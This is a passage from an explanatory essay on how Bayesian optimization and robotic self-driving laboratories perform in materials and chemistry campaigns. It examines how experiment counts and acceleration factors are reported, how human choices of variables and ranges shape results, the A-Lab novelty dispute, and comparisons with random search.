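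A shortcut is to choose the first experiment, pretend its result matched the prediction, update the model and then choose the second. In the example, pretending to have tested x = 0.5 leaves the prediction at x = 0.3 unchanged but cuts its standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.32. The expected improvement there falls from 0.15 to 0.09, so a program with more mixtures to choose from would probably choose a different one for its second experiment. Simulations now often include both batches and noise. *Choosing a Suitable Acquisition Function for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2025), for instance, compares rules on stand-ins for materials problems, with 24 starting experiments, batches of four and noise of up to 20% of the full range of results.

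### Where the information came from

The predictions in the example depend on two results and on a length of 0.2, which nobody measured. The table shows the predictions for the same two results with different lengths.

| Assumed length | Prediction at x = 0.3 | Prediction at x = 0.5 | Higher expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.99 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | x = 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 ± 0.47 | 0.06 ± 0.89 | x = 0.5 |
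| 1 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | x = 0.3 |

With a length of 0.05, the two experiments provide almost no information about either candidate. With a length of 1, the program assigns almost no probability to either candidate beating 0.5. If quality actually varies on a scale of 0.2, that probability is far too low, and the program could reject a good mixture without testing it.

(Expected improvement in the last row is below two millionths for both candidates. Computers handle such tiny numbers poorly, so newer systems often use the logarithm of expected improvement, as *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) does.)

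The program can try to learn the length from the data, usually by choosing the length that makes the observed results most probable. That doesn't help here, because two experiments so far apart can't show how quickly quality changes between them. The two results are almost exactly as probable with a length of 0.05 as with 0.2, and only about 19% less probable with a length of 1.

More experiments would help, but real problems also have more unknowns to estimate. Programs usually fit a separate length scale for each variable, and a very long one means that the variable hardly matters. Finding out which variables matter therefore uses some of the few experiments available. Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* that poor early estimates can stall the rest of a campaign, because the program may mistake a real effect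 for noise or use its trials on variables that make no difference.

They propose choosing the starting experiments partly to reveal the lengths, rather than only to cover the space evenly as the enzyme researchers did. In their tests on simulated and real problems, this gave more accurate models and better final results than standard starting sets, especially when there was time for only a few large batches. But the method's performance still depends strongly on its starting experiments, according to Antonio Candelieri of the University of Milano-Bicocca, whose remarks at the 2025 seminar appear in the summary published by Branke and colleagues.

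People can also supply knowledge that the data lack. A chemist who knows roughly how sharply a reaction responds to temperature can give the program a range of plausible length scales, and the program will then need stronger evidence to adopt one outside that range. The chemist can also supply a hunch about where the best mixture lies. One method that Hvarfner helped to develop multiplies the acquisition function by the user's guess and gives the guess less weight as results accumulate, so a bad hunch does less harm over time.

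The mathematics still makes good use of its starting assumptions. But the formulas combine assumptions with results to make predictions, and when there are only a few results, the predictions depend heavily on the assumptions. In the example, two experiments were informative about the untried mixtures because someone had chosen the kernel and its length before the first experiment.

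## Materials and chemistry campaigns that reached their targets in tens of experiments

Published counts of experiments often start when the program begins to choose them, which can make a campaign look shorter than it was. Adesiji and colleagues note that comparisons of self-driving laboratories often leave out the experiments researchers ran to set the ranges of the variables or to get the laboratory working. Leaving these out is reasonable for a laboratory that will run many campaigns in the same search space, since each campaign can use the early work, but it is less reasonable in an argument about learning from few experiments, because the early results may be most of the information the program has.

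Six campaigns show how much the number of experiments can vary. In the earliest, Xue, Balachandran and colleagues (2016) looked for a better shape-memory alloy, a metal that recovers its original shape when heated (*Accelerated search for materials with targeted properties by adaptive design*). Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020) used CAMEO, a program that controls an X-ray instrument, to look for an optical memory material (*On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*). Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020) built BEAR, which 3D-prints small structures and crushes them to find the toughest (*A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*). Bateni, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) describe a laboratory that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light shines on them (*Smart Dope*). The other two campaigns appear in the review by Adesiji and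 colleagues. Wu and colleagues made four-armed gold nanoparticles called tetrapods, and Liu and colleagues made thin films of perovskite, a crystal used in solar cells.

| Campaign | Variables | Experiments before the program began choosing | Experiments the program chose | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-memory alloy | 3 | 22 alloys | 36, with the best in the sixth round of four | The 22 starting alloys | Temperature gap of 1.84 K, down from 3.15 K |
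| Optical memory material (CAMEO) | 2 | Optical scans of all 177 samples | 19 | Measuring all 177 samples | Bandgap change of 0.76 eV, against 0.23 eV for a standard material |
| Printed structures (BEAR) | 4 | None given to the model | 100 in each of six campaigns | 1,800 tests of 600 designs | Five of the six campaigns beat the grid's best design |
| Quantum dots (Smart Dope) | 9 | 150, plus a preliminary screening | 10, with the best at the fourth | The 150 earlier experiments | Quantum yield of 158%, up from 151% |
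| Gold tetrapods | 7 | Not listed in the review | 30 | Random choice | Random choice never met the last of four requirements |
| Perovskite films | 6 | Not listed in the review | 85 | Evenly spread conditions | Four times as many good films |

### Four experiments or 154

Smart Dope has nine variables, the most of the six, and seems to have needed the fewest experiments. The variables were the reaction temperature and the flow rates of eight liquids. The goal was to maximize quantum yield, the number of photons a material emits for each one it absorbs. The yield can exceed 100% in these crystals because one absorbed photon can carry enough energy for two emitted ones.

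The researchers first changed one variable at a time, which gave a best yield of 136% and helped them set the range for each variable. They then made 150 recipes spread evenly over those ranges, the best of which reached 151%. They trained a surrogate model on these results, using an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. The program began choosing experiments only after this, in five separate campaigns of ten experiments, each with a different selection method.

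The campaign that used expected improvement reached 158% on its fourth experiment. The one that used the upper confidence bound reached 153%, and the one that always tested the highest prediction reached only 130%.

Adesiji and colleagues list an acceleration factor of 37.5 for Smart Dope, which is 150 divided by 4. They mention that the 150 experiments supplied the training data, but they count those experiments only for the reference method. Counting them for both methods gives 150 divided by 154, or about one.

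To test how much the training data mattered, one of the five campaigns in the original paper used expected improvement without the 150 results. It underperformed within its ten experiments, as did random choice. The selection rule was the same, so the program's speed evidently depended on what was already known about the space from the 150 experiments.

The last four experiments still found a better recipe than 150 evenly spread ones had. But each campaign ran only once, and optical readings for a repeated recipe had standard deviations of 2.5% to 4.9%. The final yield was less than 5% above the best of the 150, so a single reading of 158% would be weak evidence of an improvement. A lucky reading is less likely, though, because the laboratory then made the winning recipe continuously for five hours with a steady yield.

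According to the paper, 158% is the highest yield reported for this class of quantum dots. Nanowerk (2023) gives the previous record as 130%. If that is right, the first screening had already beaten the record before the program chose any experiments. The winning recipe was still informative, because it used a temperature of 240 °C, in a range that specialists had not explored much for this kind of chemistry.

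Milad Abolhasani, who led the work, said in a press release from his university, NC State, that traditional techniques would have taken years to find this recipe. Much of the speed came from the equipment, which ran the 150 experiments and one campaign of ten in 32 hours, or one every twelve minutes. At one experiment a week, 154 experiments would take about three years. Smart Dope is therefore good evidence that robots can produce data quickly, but weak evidence that a program can manage with little data.

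### A search that started without data

BEAR is a better test of learning from few experiments because its surrogate model started with no results. The structures it tested each had two round platforms joined by hollow columns. The four variables were the number of columns and their radius, wall thickness and twist angle.

The goal was toughness, the energy a structure absorbs before it fails, but any structure that withstood about 5 kilonewtons without starting to give way counted as too strong. Similarly, a car's crumple zone must absorb the energy of a crash without passing too much force to the passengers. Toughness is very hard to compute for these shapes because the columns buckle and press against each other and printing leaves random defects. When the team printed one design 240 times, the standard deviation of its toughness was about 13% of the mean.

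For comparison, the robots first tested a grid of 600 designs, with three copies of each, or 1,800 tests in all. Toughness ranged from 0.3 to 51.5 joules. The program then ran six campaigns of 100 tests each. Three used expected improvement, and three used maximum variance, a rule that always tests the design whose prediction is most uncertain. To compare the results, the team printed ten copies of the design that each campaign predicted would be best, and ten copies of the design predicted to be best from the grid data. Five of the six campaigns, including all three that used expected improvement, found a tougher design than the grid did.

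Going from 1,800 tests to 100 is an 18-fold reduction. A seventh campaign, which used several printers at once, matched the grid after 32 tests and beat it after 64. The paper describes the drop from 1,800 tests to 32, a factor of about 56, as an "almost 60-fold reduction".

Both factors are correct as counts of tests, but the reference grid tested each design three times to help average out the noise. A laboratory with a limited budget could have tested each design once and relied on the surrogate model to do the averaging. If we count designs instead of tests, the factors fall to 6 and about 19.

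The factor of 56 has another weakness. Maximum variance chose all of the first 32 tests, and that rule depends on earlier results only through the kernel, so 32 well-spread designs fixed in advance might have done nearly as well. If so, most of the saving came from a good surrogate model and a modest number of tests, and less from using each result to choose the next test. The campaigns that used expected improvement are better evidence for the value of choosing tests sequentially.

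Before the real campaigns, the team also used the grid's 1,800 results to simulate the problem and try different rules. Expected improvement did best when the noise was high, and it worked much better when it picked from a limited random set of candidates. In the simulations, maximum variance seemed to add little after about 30 tests, which is one reason the seventh campaign switched rules at 32. A team without a grid would have had to guess these settings. It might have guessed well, because expected improvement is a standard choice, but the published counts don't include the extra experiments a bad guess could have required.

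The best design had 12 columns with a twist of 131 degrees. The best design predicted from the grid also had 12 columns, but its twist was 85 degrees and its walls were half as thick. Gongora and colleagues think it would be hard to predict the best design without experiments, because several kinds of buckling contribute to its toughness. People had already designed the family of shapes it belongs to, so I would call it an improvement rather than a discovery.

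### Two new materials

Xue and colleagues found a shape-memory alloy that nobody had reported before. Such alloys switch between two crystal structures as their temperature changes, at a higher temperature on heating than on cooling. A wide gap between the two temperatures leads to fatigue over many cycles. They wanted the smallest possible gap in nickel-titanium alloys with copper, iron and palladium replacing some of the nickel.

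The team first made 22 alloys, the best of which had a gap of 3.15 K. The program then proposed four alloys at a time for nine rounds. The best of these had a gap of 1.84 K and came in the sixth round, so finding it took at most 46 alloys, including the first 22.

The starting alloys can serve as a rough reference, since the researchers didn't run a separate reference campaign. If the program had chosen its 36 alloys no better than people chose the first 22, we would expect only one or two to beat the best of the 22, but 14 did. This is good evidence that the program's choices were informed, although it doesn't show how many alloys a metallurgist would have needed.

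The paper puts the number of possible alloys at 797,504, which makes 58 seem tiny. But that number depends on the step size. The researchers let each ingredient vary in steps of 0.1%, and steps of 1% would give only about 1,100 alloys over the same ranges. Neighboring alloys usually behave alike, so the larger number exaggerates how much there was to learn. (Fine steps can still be useful, and the winning alloy contains 0.8% copper, 2.3% iron and 0.2% palladium.)

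People also supplied a good deal of metallurgical knowledge. They chose this family of alloys because it had shown promise in recent experiments. They gave the model six properties averaged over each alloy's ingredients, including measures of atomic size and the number of valence electrons, instead of the raw percentages. Earlier work on 60 to 70 related alloys had linked such properties to the temperatures at which the crystal structure changes. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists reliance on such handcrafted features among the limits of the first self-driving laboratories.

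The researchers also used the 22 starting alloys to choose the method. They hid some of the results, used different combinations of model and selection rule to search for the best alloy, and repeated this 2,000 times. Some combinations did worse than random choice. The best combination paired the knowledge gradient with a support vector machine, another kind of statistical model, so a team that picked a familiar combination might have needed to test more alloys.

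How much the new alloy improves on earlier ones depends on which alloys are compared. Other researchers had reported almost no gap for an alloy of titanium, nickel, copper and palladium, but Xue and colleagues measured 16 K using their own method. That alloy goes through a different change of crystal structure from the new 1.84 K alloy. The program's best alloy with the same type of change as the palladium alloy had a gap of 9.1 K, which is a fairer comparison and still a large improvement.

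CAMEO's discovery led to a working device. Rewritable discs store data in alloys of germanium, antimony and tellurium that switch between a glassy and a crystalline state. Kusne and colleagues wanted the alloy whose optical bandgap, roughly the lowest photon energy it absorbs, changes most between the two states. A larger change lets one memory cell hold more distinguishable levels.

The program found an alloy with more than three times the bandgap change of the standard material. The alloy is a very fine mixture of two crystal structures. The team reproduced its properties on several wafers. Memory devices made from it had up to 50% more levels than devices made from the standard alloy and remained stable over 30,000 switching cycles.

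CAMEO found the alloy on its nineteenth experiment, but these experiments did not include making the samples. People had already deposited 177 compositions on a single wafer and scanned all of them optically in both states, so the raw data for calculating every bandgap change existed before the program started. At each step, the program chose one composition and aimed the X-ray beam at it, while an expert calculated the bandgap change from the existing scan. CAMEO was still useful because it reduced X-ray time and expert labor, cutting the search from more than 90 hours to about 10.

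The program also used the optical scans from the beginning to estimate which compositions shared a crystal structure. Extreme properties often occur within particular structures or at the boundaries between them, so the program used active learning to map the structures first. It then searched the most promising region and found the best alloy at a boundary between structures.

After measuring the whole wafer, the researchers simulated the search 100 times from random starting points. CAMEO got within 1% of the best value in its first 20 steps in 31% of these runs, so the original run was somewhat lucky. A standard Gaussian process with the upper confidence bound did so in 10%. Picking 20 of the 177 samples at random would include the best one 11% of the time, so standard Bayesian optimization had no visible advantage on this measure. At its largest, CAMEO's average lead over the standard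 method was about 35 steps, 25 of which came from using the optical scans.

This is some of the clearest evidence from the six campaigns about where the efficiency came from. The program usually needed far fewer steps when it had relevant measurements and some physics to work from, while a well-known method that lacked them did about as well as chance over the first 20 steps.

Repeating a campaign helps show whether its success was luck. Seifrid and colleagues describe a laboratory that ran two independent campaigns to improve a film used in solar cells, varying the amount of an additive and the heating time. Both campaigns found the same best recipe, each in less than 30 hours. This was an easy case, though, because there were only two variables.

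### Open-ended goals and fixed targets

None of the four campaigns described in detail had a numerical target. The researchers sought the highest or lowest value they could get, and they counted a campaign as a success if it beat the comparison they had chosen. This is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it makes "reached its target in tens of experiments" a weaker claim than it sounds, because researchers with an open-ended goal can always report a best result, even one that would have missed a fixed target.

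The gold tetrapod study comes closer to having a fixed target. Wu and colleagues ranked four requirements for how the particles should respond to light, and gave the program 30 experiments to search over seven variables. According to Adesiji and colleagues, random choice sometimes met three of the requirements but never the fourth. This is a more demanding test than finding a slightly higher maximum, and both methods were tested with real experiments.

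The review also lists an acceleration factor of 10 for the tetrapods. Because random choice never reached the full target within the budget, this factor must refer to an easier goal or to an estimate of how long random choice would have taken, which makes it less convincing than the plain result.

The perovskite campaign used a different measure of success, the number of high-performing films found. Liu and colleagues could test fewer than 100 sets of manufacturing conditions, and within 85 the program found four times as many of these films as testing evenly spread conditions did. Much of this advantage is expected, because the program returns to good regions once it has found them. A higher count is useful to a manufacturer who wants several workable recipes, but it doesn't show how quickly the program found the first one.

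In *Noise-Aware Machine Learning*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for copper-based shape-memory alloys that could protect equipment from brief overheating by absorbing a lot of heat as they change structure. The change had to start between 100 and 200 °C. The researchers first estimated how noisy their existing data were, so that the model wouldn't treat measurement errors as real effects. The search led to four alloys that start to change between 125 and 163 °C, well within the required range, but the researchers set no specific target for the amount of heat absorbed.

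*Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, November 2026) reports that a University of Nottingham laboratory used active learning to identify and prepare candidate materials for heat-resistant coatings. This report is harder to use as evidence because it gives neither the number of experiments nor any measurement of how well the materials block heat. The main achievement seems to be the automation, since the robots had to combine accurate liquid handling with work in a high-temperature furnace.

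### New results in familiar chemistry

*Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (2021) describes Clio, a robot that mixes the liquids that carry charge inside lithium batteries. Clio searched mixtures of three common solvents and one common salt. Chemists had already studied these mixtures heavily, but Clio found a peak in conductivity that nobody had reported. The best mixture contained almost none of one solvent.

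Battery makers want better batteries, and high conductivity is only a proxy for that. A researcher therefore took several promising mixtures from the robot's rack and injected them by hand into test cells, along with a standard mixture chosen in advance. The program could optimize conductivity, but people had to decide that it was worth optimizing and then check that it mattered in a battery.

*Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions* (Angello, Rathore and colleagues, 2022) may be more widely useful to chemists. It studied Suzuki coupling, a widely used reaction that joins two molecular fragments with a carbon-carbon bond. Chemists usually optimize conditions for one pair of fragments, or for a narrow range of them. Angello and colleagues wanted one set of conditions that would work well for many different pairs, so they had to search combinations of fragments as well as combinations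 of conditions.

There were far too many combinations to test, so the researchers first used existing data to select a smaller set. A model then chose experiments that would reduce its uncertainty, and a robot ran them. The resulting conditions gave twice the average yield of a widely used benchmark that chemists had developed by traditional methods. Other chemists can use the conditions with their own fragments, so they are useful for more than one product.

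Another Suzuki campaign described by Seifrid and colleagues aimed to favor one form of a molecule over its mirror-like alternative around a double bond. It took 192 reactions over four days, in batches of eight, and greatly improved the selectivity. The choice of ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst, proved vital. The original paper, *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* (2021), concludes that the most critical part of successful optimization was defining a meaningful, broad and unbiased set of variables. If the researchers had left the ligand out of that set, the program could have run all 192 reactions without testing a different ligand.

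## The case that the methods work only in search spaces people have prepared

A chemist who leaves the ligand out of a search can't correct the mistake with later experiments. People who hold the third position think the same is true of every choice made before the first trial: the question, the variables, their ranges, the measurement, what counts as success and when to stop. On this view, people had already learned much of what there was to learn from earlier experiments and used it to make those choices, but those experiments aren't included in the campaign's total.

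A made-up example shows how large the uncounted part could be. Suppose 30 factors might affect a reaction and a chemist picks four of them to vary. There are 27,405 ways to pick four factors from 30, so finding the one right set takes about 15 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the options. If the program then finds a recipe in the top 0.1% of those the four variables allow, it narrows the options by a factor of 1,000, which takes about 10 bits, fewer than the chemist supplied. If the useful range of each variable is a tenth of what the equipment allows, a chemist who knows where that range lies supplies another 3.3 bits per variable, or about 13 for all four.

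The example assumes that only one set of variables will work, which overstates the chemist's contribution. If just two of the 30 factors matter, any of the 378 sets of four that include both will work, and picking one of them takes only about 6 bits of information. A chemist who picks variables out of habit may also pick the wrong ones and so contribute nothing useful.

A program that learns can raise its chance of success per trial as it goes, but Schrier, Norquist and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *In Pursuit of the Exceptional* that this chance ultimately depends on how people frame the problem, because the framing determines where anyone looks. They use a formula in which each of N independent trials succeeds with probability p, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With forty trials, that chance is about 4% if p is 0.1% and 87% if p is 5%.

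### The question and the variables

*When Less is More* (Weichert, Ernis and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a plastic that contains recycled material and is suitable for thin bags of chips or sweets. Process engineers turned this goal into numerical targets. The melted plastic should flow at close to 10 grams per ten minutes in a standard test, and the finished material needed a stiffness of at least 1,500 megapascals and an impact strength of at least 8 kilojoules per square meter. They also chose the four ingredients and capped two of them, at 30% and 20% of the mixture. They then ran 25 experiments in three batches over two days. Two recipes met the minimums for both stiffness and impact strength, and the best flow rate was 6.65.

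The researchers expected Bayesian optimization to do at least as well with the same budget, especially with expert help. They took the engineers' records of 430 earlier experiments, kept the 50 that were usable, and added properties from the suppliers' data sheets, which raised the number of variables from four to eleven. The first search failed because none of the earlier experiments had met both limits. The model therefore predicted that no recipe had any real chance of meeting them, and the program had nothing to propose. The team then tried loosening the limits, and later aiming for impact strength first, but in each of these searches only one recipe met the impact limit. When they dropped the data-sheet properties and the old experiments and went back to the four proportions, ten of the 25 recipes met both limits.

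However, nobody made any of these plastics. The team scored each proposed recipe with a statistical model of past results. When they simplified the search, they also replaced that scoring model with one based only on the engineers' 25 experiments, so some of the improvement may come from the new scoring model. The best flow rate was 6.13, farther from the goal of 10 than the engineers' best. Still, people compared the program's results with the engineers', suspected the extra variables and removed them, which the program had no way to do itself.

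Expert knowledge can also harm a search when it is incomplete. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports a controlled test in which four language models guided a search using descriptions of the physics. A full, accurate description improved the search with all four models. An accurate but coarse description made it about 20% worse than the standard method, roughly as bad as a description with the physics deliberately reversed.

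### Ranges and the habits behind them

Replaying a finished campaign with different starting knowledge can show roughly how much good ranges help. *HypBO* (2023) does this with a 2020 study in which a robot ran 1,119 chemistry experiments. Confining the search to the region that those experiments had shown to be best made it much faster. Using only what the chemists had believed before the study gave a modest gain, partly because some of their beliefs were wrong. The smaller gain is a fairer estimate of what expert hunches contribute, since nobody starts with the results. But in both replays the program worked with variables that the chemists had already chosen.

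The same study also tested hints that deliberately pointed the program at the worst regions. These slowed the search, but not badly, because the program could abandon a hint that wasn't working. A bad range does more lasting damage because the program can't abandon it.

People often choose the ranges and lists of options for reasons other than chemistry. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, which draws on 66,000 experiments, explains that cost, supply or the work of purifying the product can keep a superior reagent off the list. These reasons are sensible in a drug company, but a program that searches the list will report the best of what remains, and its data will not show that a better reagent was missing.

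Chemists' habits may matter even more. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied a family of crystals in which metal oxides form around an organic molecule called an amine. Chemists had reported 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 different amines, but 70 of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. The team also had laboratory notebooks covering 557 related reactions that three students ran over three years. The students worked almost entirely at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe.

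These habits would make sense if the popular choices worked better. To test this, the team ran 548 reactions with 55 amines, choosing the acidity and the quantities at random. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the popular amines worked better. They weren't cheaper either.

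The habits also affected what a machine could learn. The team trained one model on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, then tested both on 110 new reactions. The model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time, and the other was right 69% of the time. Their predictions differed for 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong about 16 of them.

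The 110 test reactions were also chosen at random, which probably favored the model trained on random data. In a follow-up with the amines from those reactions, both models made suggestions of their own for two amines, and the model trained on human choices did slightly better on these, with 16 successes in 20 against 12. But for six other amines, only the model trained on random data made suggestions of its own, and at least one worked for each amine. Even the random reactions relied on human preparation, because the chemists set physically sensible limits and centered the choices on published recipes.

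An individual chemist can reasonably prefer familiar conditions, which *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls a rational way to make success likely. But this preference causes problems for anyone who later uses the record to set ranges or train a surrogate model. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that standard methods, including Gaussian processes, cannot identify predictions that are unreliable because examples are missing. A Gaussian process does become less certain away from its data, so the warning is too broad for variables the model includes. But it is right about variables left out of the model. If every reaction took place at pH 8 and the model doesn't include pH, its margin of error can't widen for a reaction at pH 5.

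### Fitting the experiment to the method

People also have to put the experiment into a form the program can handle. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, point out that standard Bayesian optimization needs a fixed series of steps, a clear list of variables and at least one final measurement. Many real experiments don't meet these requirements, so researchers adapt and simplify them first.

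To make a perovskite solar cell, for example, a laboratory deposits several layers in turn, and it can measure the cell's efficiency only when the device is complete. A person who saw that the second layer had come out badly would probably stop there, but a laboratory following the standard method completes the device, measures it and moves on. Researchers can instead optimize each layer separately, but then they miss how the layers affect one another.

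Torresi and Friederich's own method removes part of this restriction. The program can pause work on a sample after an early stage, take a cheap measurement and decide whether to continue with that sample or start another. The method beat the standard one in a wide range of benchmark tests. Better algorithms can therefore relax the fixed sequence that the usual algorithm requires, but people still have to divide the process into stages and decide which cheap measurements are worth taking.

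### What the A-Lab made

A long dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, involved measurement, success and stopping. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

According to the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), people chose targets that calculations predicted to be stable and that would not react with air. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar compounds, and a second model proposed a temperature. After robots made and scanned a powder, software compared its X-ray pattern with calculated ones and estimated how much of the powder was the target. If the target made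 up half or less, an active learning program suggested different starting powders, and continued until the target made up most of the product or the available recipes ran out.

By the corrected count, the laboratory tested 353 recipes for 57 targets, about six for each, and made 36 of the targets. Recipes from models trained on the literature produced 30 of the 36, and active learning, which used the results of the laboratory's own experiments, produced the other six. That is a fairly small share, though the first recipes for those six targets had failed. Credit is hard to divide in such systems. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) argues that performance should be credited to the whole system unless someone tests what each part adds.

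Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures. Chemists routinely deal with slow reactions by grinding the powder again and heating it longer or at a higher temperature, but the active learning program could not choose either step. When the researchers did this by hand, they made two more of the targets.

The dispute was mostly about what the successful products were. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticized the A-Lab paper on social media soon after it appeared, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton for a full analysis. In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

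Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered crystals. In a disordered crystal, two metals can share the same positions at random, whereas in an ordered one each metal has its own positions. The database of predicted compounds contained only ordered structures, because the calculations can't represent a fraction of an atom. A well-known disordered compound could therefore have an ordered version in the database that appeared to be new.

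They examined 36 products that the paper had classed as full successes, including two that people had finished by hand, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
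| The compound was already in the reference database | 3 |

Five of the products were relatives of the pigment Naples yellow. In the one containing tin, the tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost identically, so the laboratory's only test could hardly distinguish the predicted ordered crystal from a disordered one that chemists had described in the 1980s. The critics could explain the measured pattern with that older compound and some leftover tin oxide. They had to reconstruct the data from published figures and did not claim their own fits were definitive.

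Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he provided further data to confirm that the laboratory had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyze the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do on its own. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence supported the claim that the products had the right ingredients. But an ordered crystal and a disordered version of it have the same ingredients, so this evidence could not show whether the compounds were new.

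Nature published a correction about two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret the claim of novelty. They had meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and the paper's title no longer includes the word "novel." They also removed one compound that had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes. After they reanalyzed the patterns by hand and reviewers checked the work, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. The critics also examined 36 products, but this is a coincidence.

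The critics were right about novelty, while the correction defends most of the laboratory's identifications. These conclusions are more compatible than they look, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and the critics had recognized many of those versions as known compounds. How well the A-Lab did therefore depends on how people defined success. The critics also objected to the 50% threshold, because solid-state chemists normally want a nearly pure sample before they claim a new material.

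The active learning program chose recipes to raise a score that measured how much of the powder matched the target. The score did not compare the product with every known compound that might explain the same pattern. A program can choose experiments well and still misinterpret their results. Such errors can also affect the search, because the program used its interpretation of each product to select later recipes. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication but that for now "a knowledgeable human is needed" to establish what the laboratory has made.

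The A-Lab has since gained an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments. It works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), but people still have to verify its output.

### Results nobody was looking for

An optimizer reduces each experiment to a score, so it ignores anything else that happened. Springer Nature Communities' *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised* argues that automated systems register a surprise only if someone has set them up to measure surprise. The essay adds that the most important surprises are often signs that the search space lacks a dimension, and that laboratories tend to filter these out as noise or contamination.

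Schrier and colleagues give an example from superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance below a certain temperature. The first copper-oxide superconductors mattered because their composition contradicted the accepted view of which materials could superconduct, and because chemists could easily make variations on them, which soon transformed the field. The temperature at which they worked wasn't exceptionally high, so a program that scored materials only by temperature would have recorded a modest result.

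*Using automated serendipity* (2021), a study of perovskites, shows how a variable left out of the search space can affect the results. It analyzes 8,470 reactions that a robotic system ran over 20 months. The rate at which crystals formed differed with the humidity of the air. The researchers then used the robots to run 1,296 controlled experiments with small amounts of added water, and found that traces of water could help or hinder crystal formation.

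An ordinary Bayesian optimization program would have recorded that the same recipe gave crystals in some weeks and none in others. Its Gaussian process would have attributed the difference to its noise term. The program might have repeated some measurements or given them less weight, but it could not have identified humidity as a possible cause, because humidity wasn't one of its variables.

The case also partly supports automation, because a record of thousands of reactions, all made in much the same way, is what someone needs to spot a small effect of the weather. Schrier and colleagues note that robots reduce the unrecorded variations that people introduce. It is also easy to score how surprising a result is, for example by dividing its distance from the prediction by the predicted standard deviation. Interpreting the score is harder, because a high one may mean a discovery, a blocked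 tube or a mislabeled bottle. Following up every high score would use the budget that the method was meant to save, so someone or something has to judge which results are worth checking.

### Researchers inherit their choices too

Most human scientists also spend most of their careers in search spaces that other people prepared, so a rule that disqualified a program as a learner for this reason would disqualify them too. A doctoral student usually gets a question from a supervisor, an instrument from the department and a standard of proof from the field. The three students who ran 557 reactions hardly ever left pH 8, but people still accept that they learned from their experiments.

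This is a good reply to anyone who says that the program's part is trivial, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that a researcher can leave the prepared space when it turns out to be wrong. The plastics team dropped seven variables, the A-Lab's chemists reground their powders, and the perovskite researchers added water. People are often slow to make such changes, as the chemists' long reliance on a few amines suggests, but the programs in these campaigns could not make them.

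In principle, a program could also change the search space, by treating the choice of variables as another search. The A-Lab's software already selected starting powders from the literature, which a chemist would do in most campaigns. Jia and colleagues recommend an almost mechanical procedure of listing every option, ruling out those that are impossible or impractical, and sampling the rest at random. A computer can easily do the sampling, and perhaps much of the ruling out, but it needs a source for the list of options.

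A machine that had to find the right four factors out of 30 by experiment alone would need trials to learn what a chemist learns from textbooks and colleagues. It could skip many of those trials if it had the same knowledge, and language models are the obvious candidate for supplying it.

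## How much the methods gain over random search and human experts

Even in a well-prepared search space, a program is only worth using if it finds good experiments sooner than random search or an expert would. Most published comparisons are with random search, because a computer can simulate it thousands of times using a table of past results, while a comparison with chemists requires their time.

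### What the pooled factors compare

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only about 40% of them tried to compare the program with another method. The researchers list 33 acceleration factors, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6, and conclude that these laboratories reach top results about six times faster than random sampling.

That median mixes several kinds of comparison. Sorting the 33 factors by reference method gives quite different numbers:

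| Reference method | Factors listed | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 2 to 100 | 5 |
| Grid or evenly spread experiments | 6 | 2.5 to 61 | 35 |
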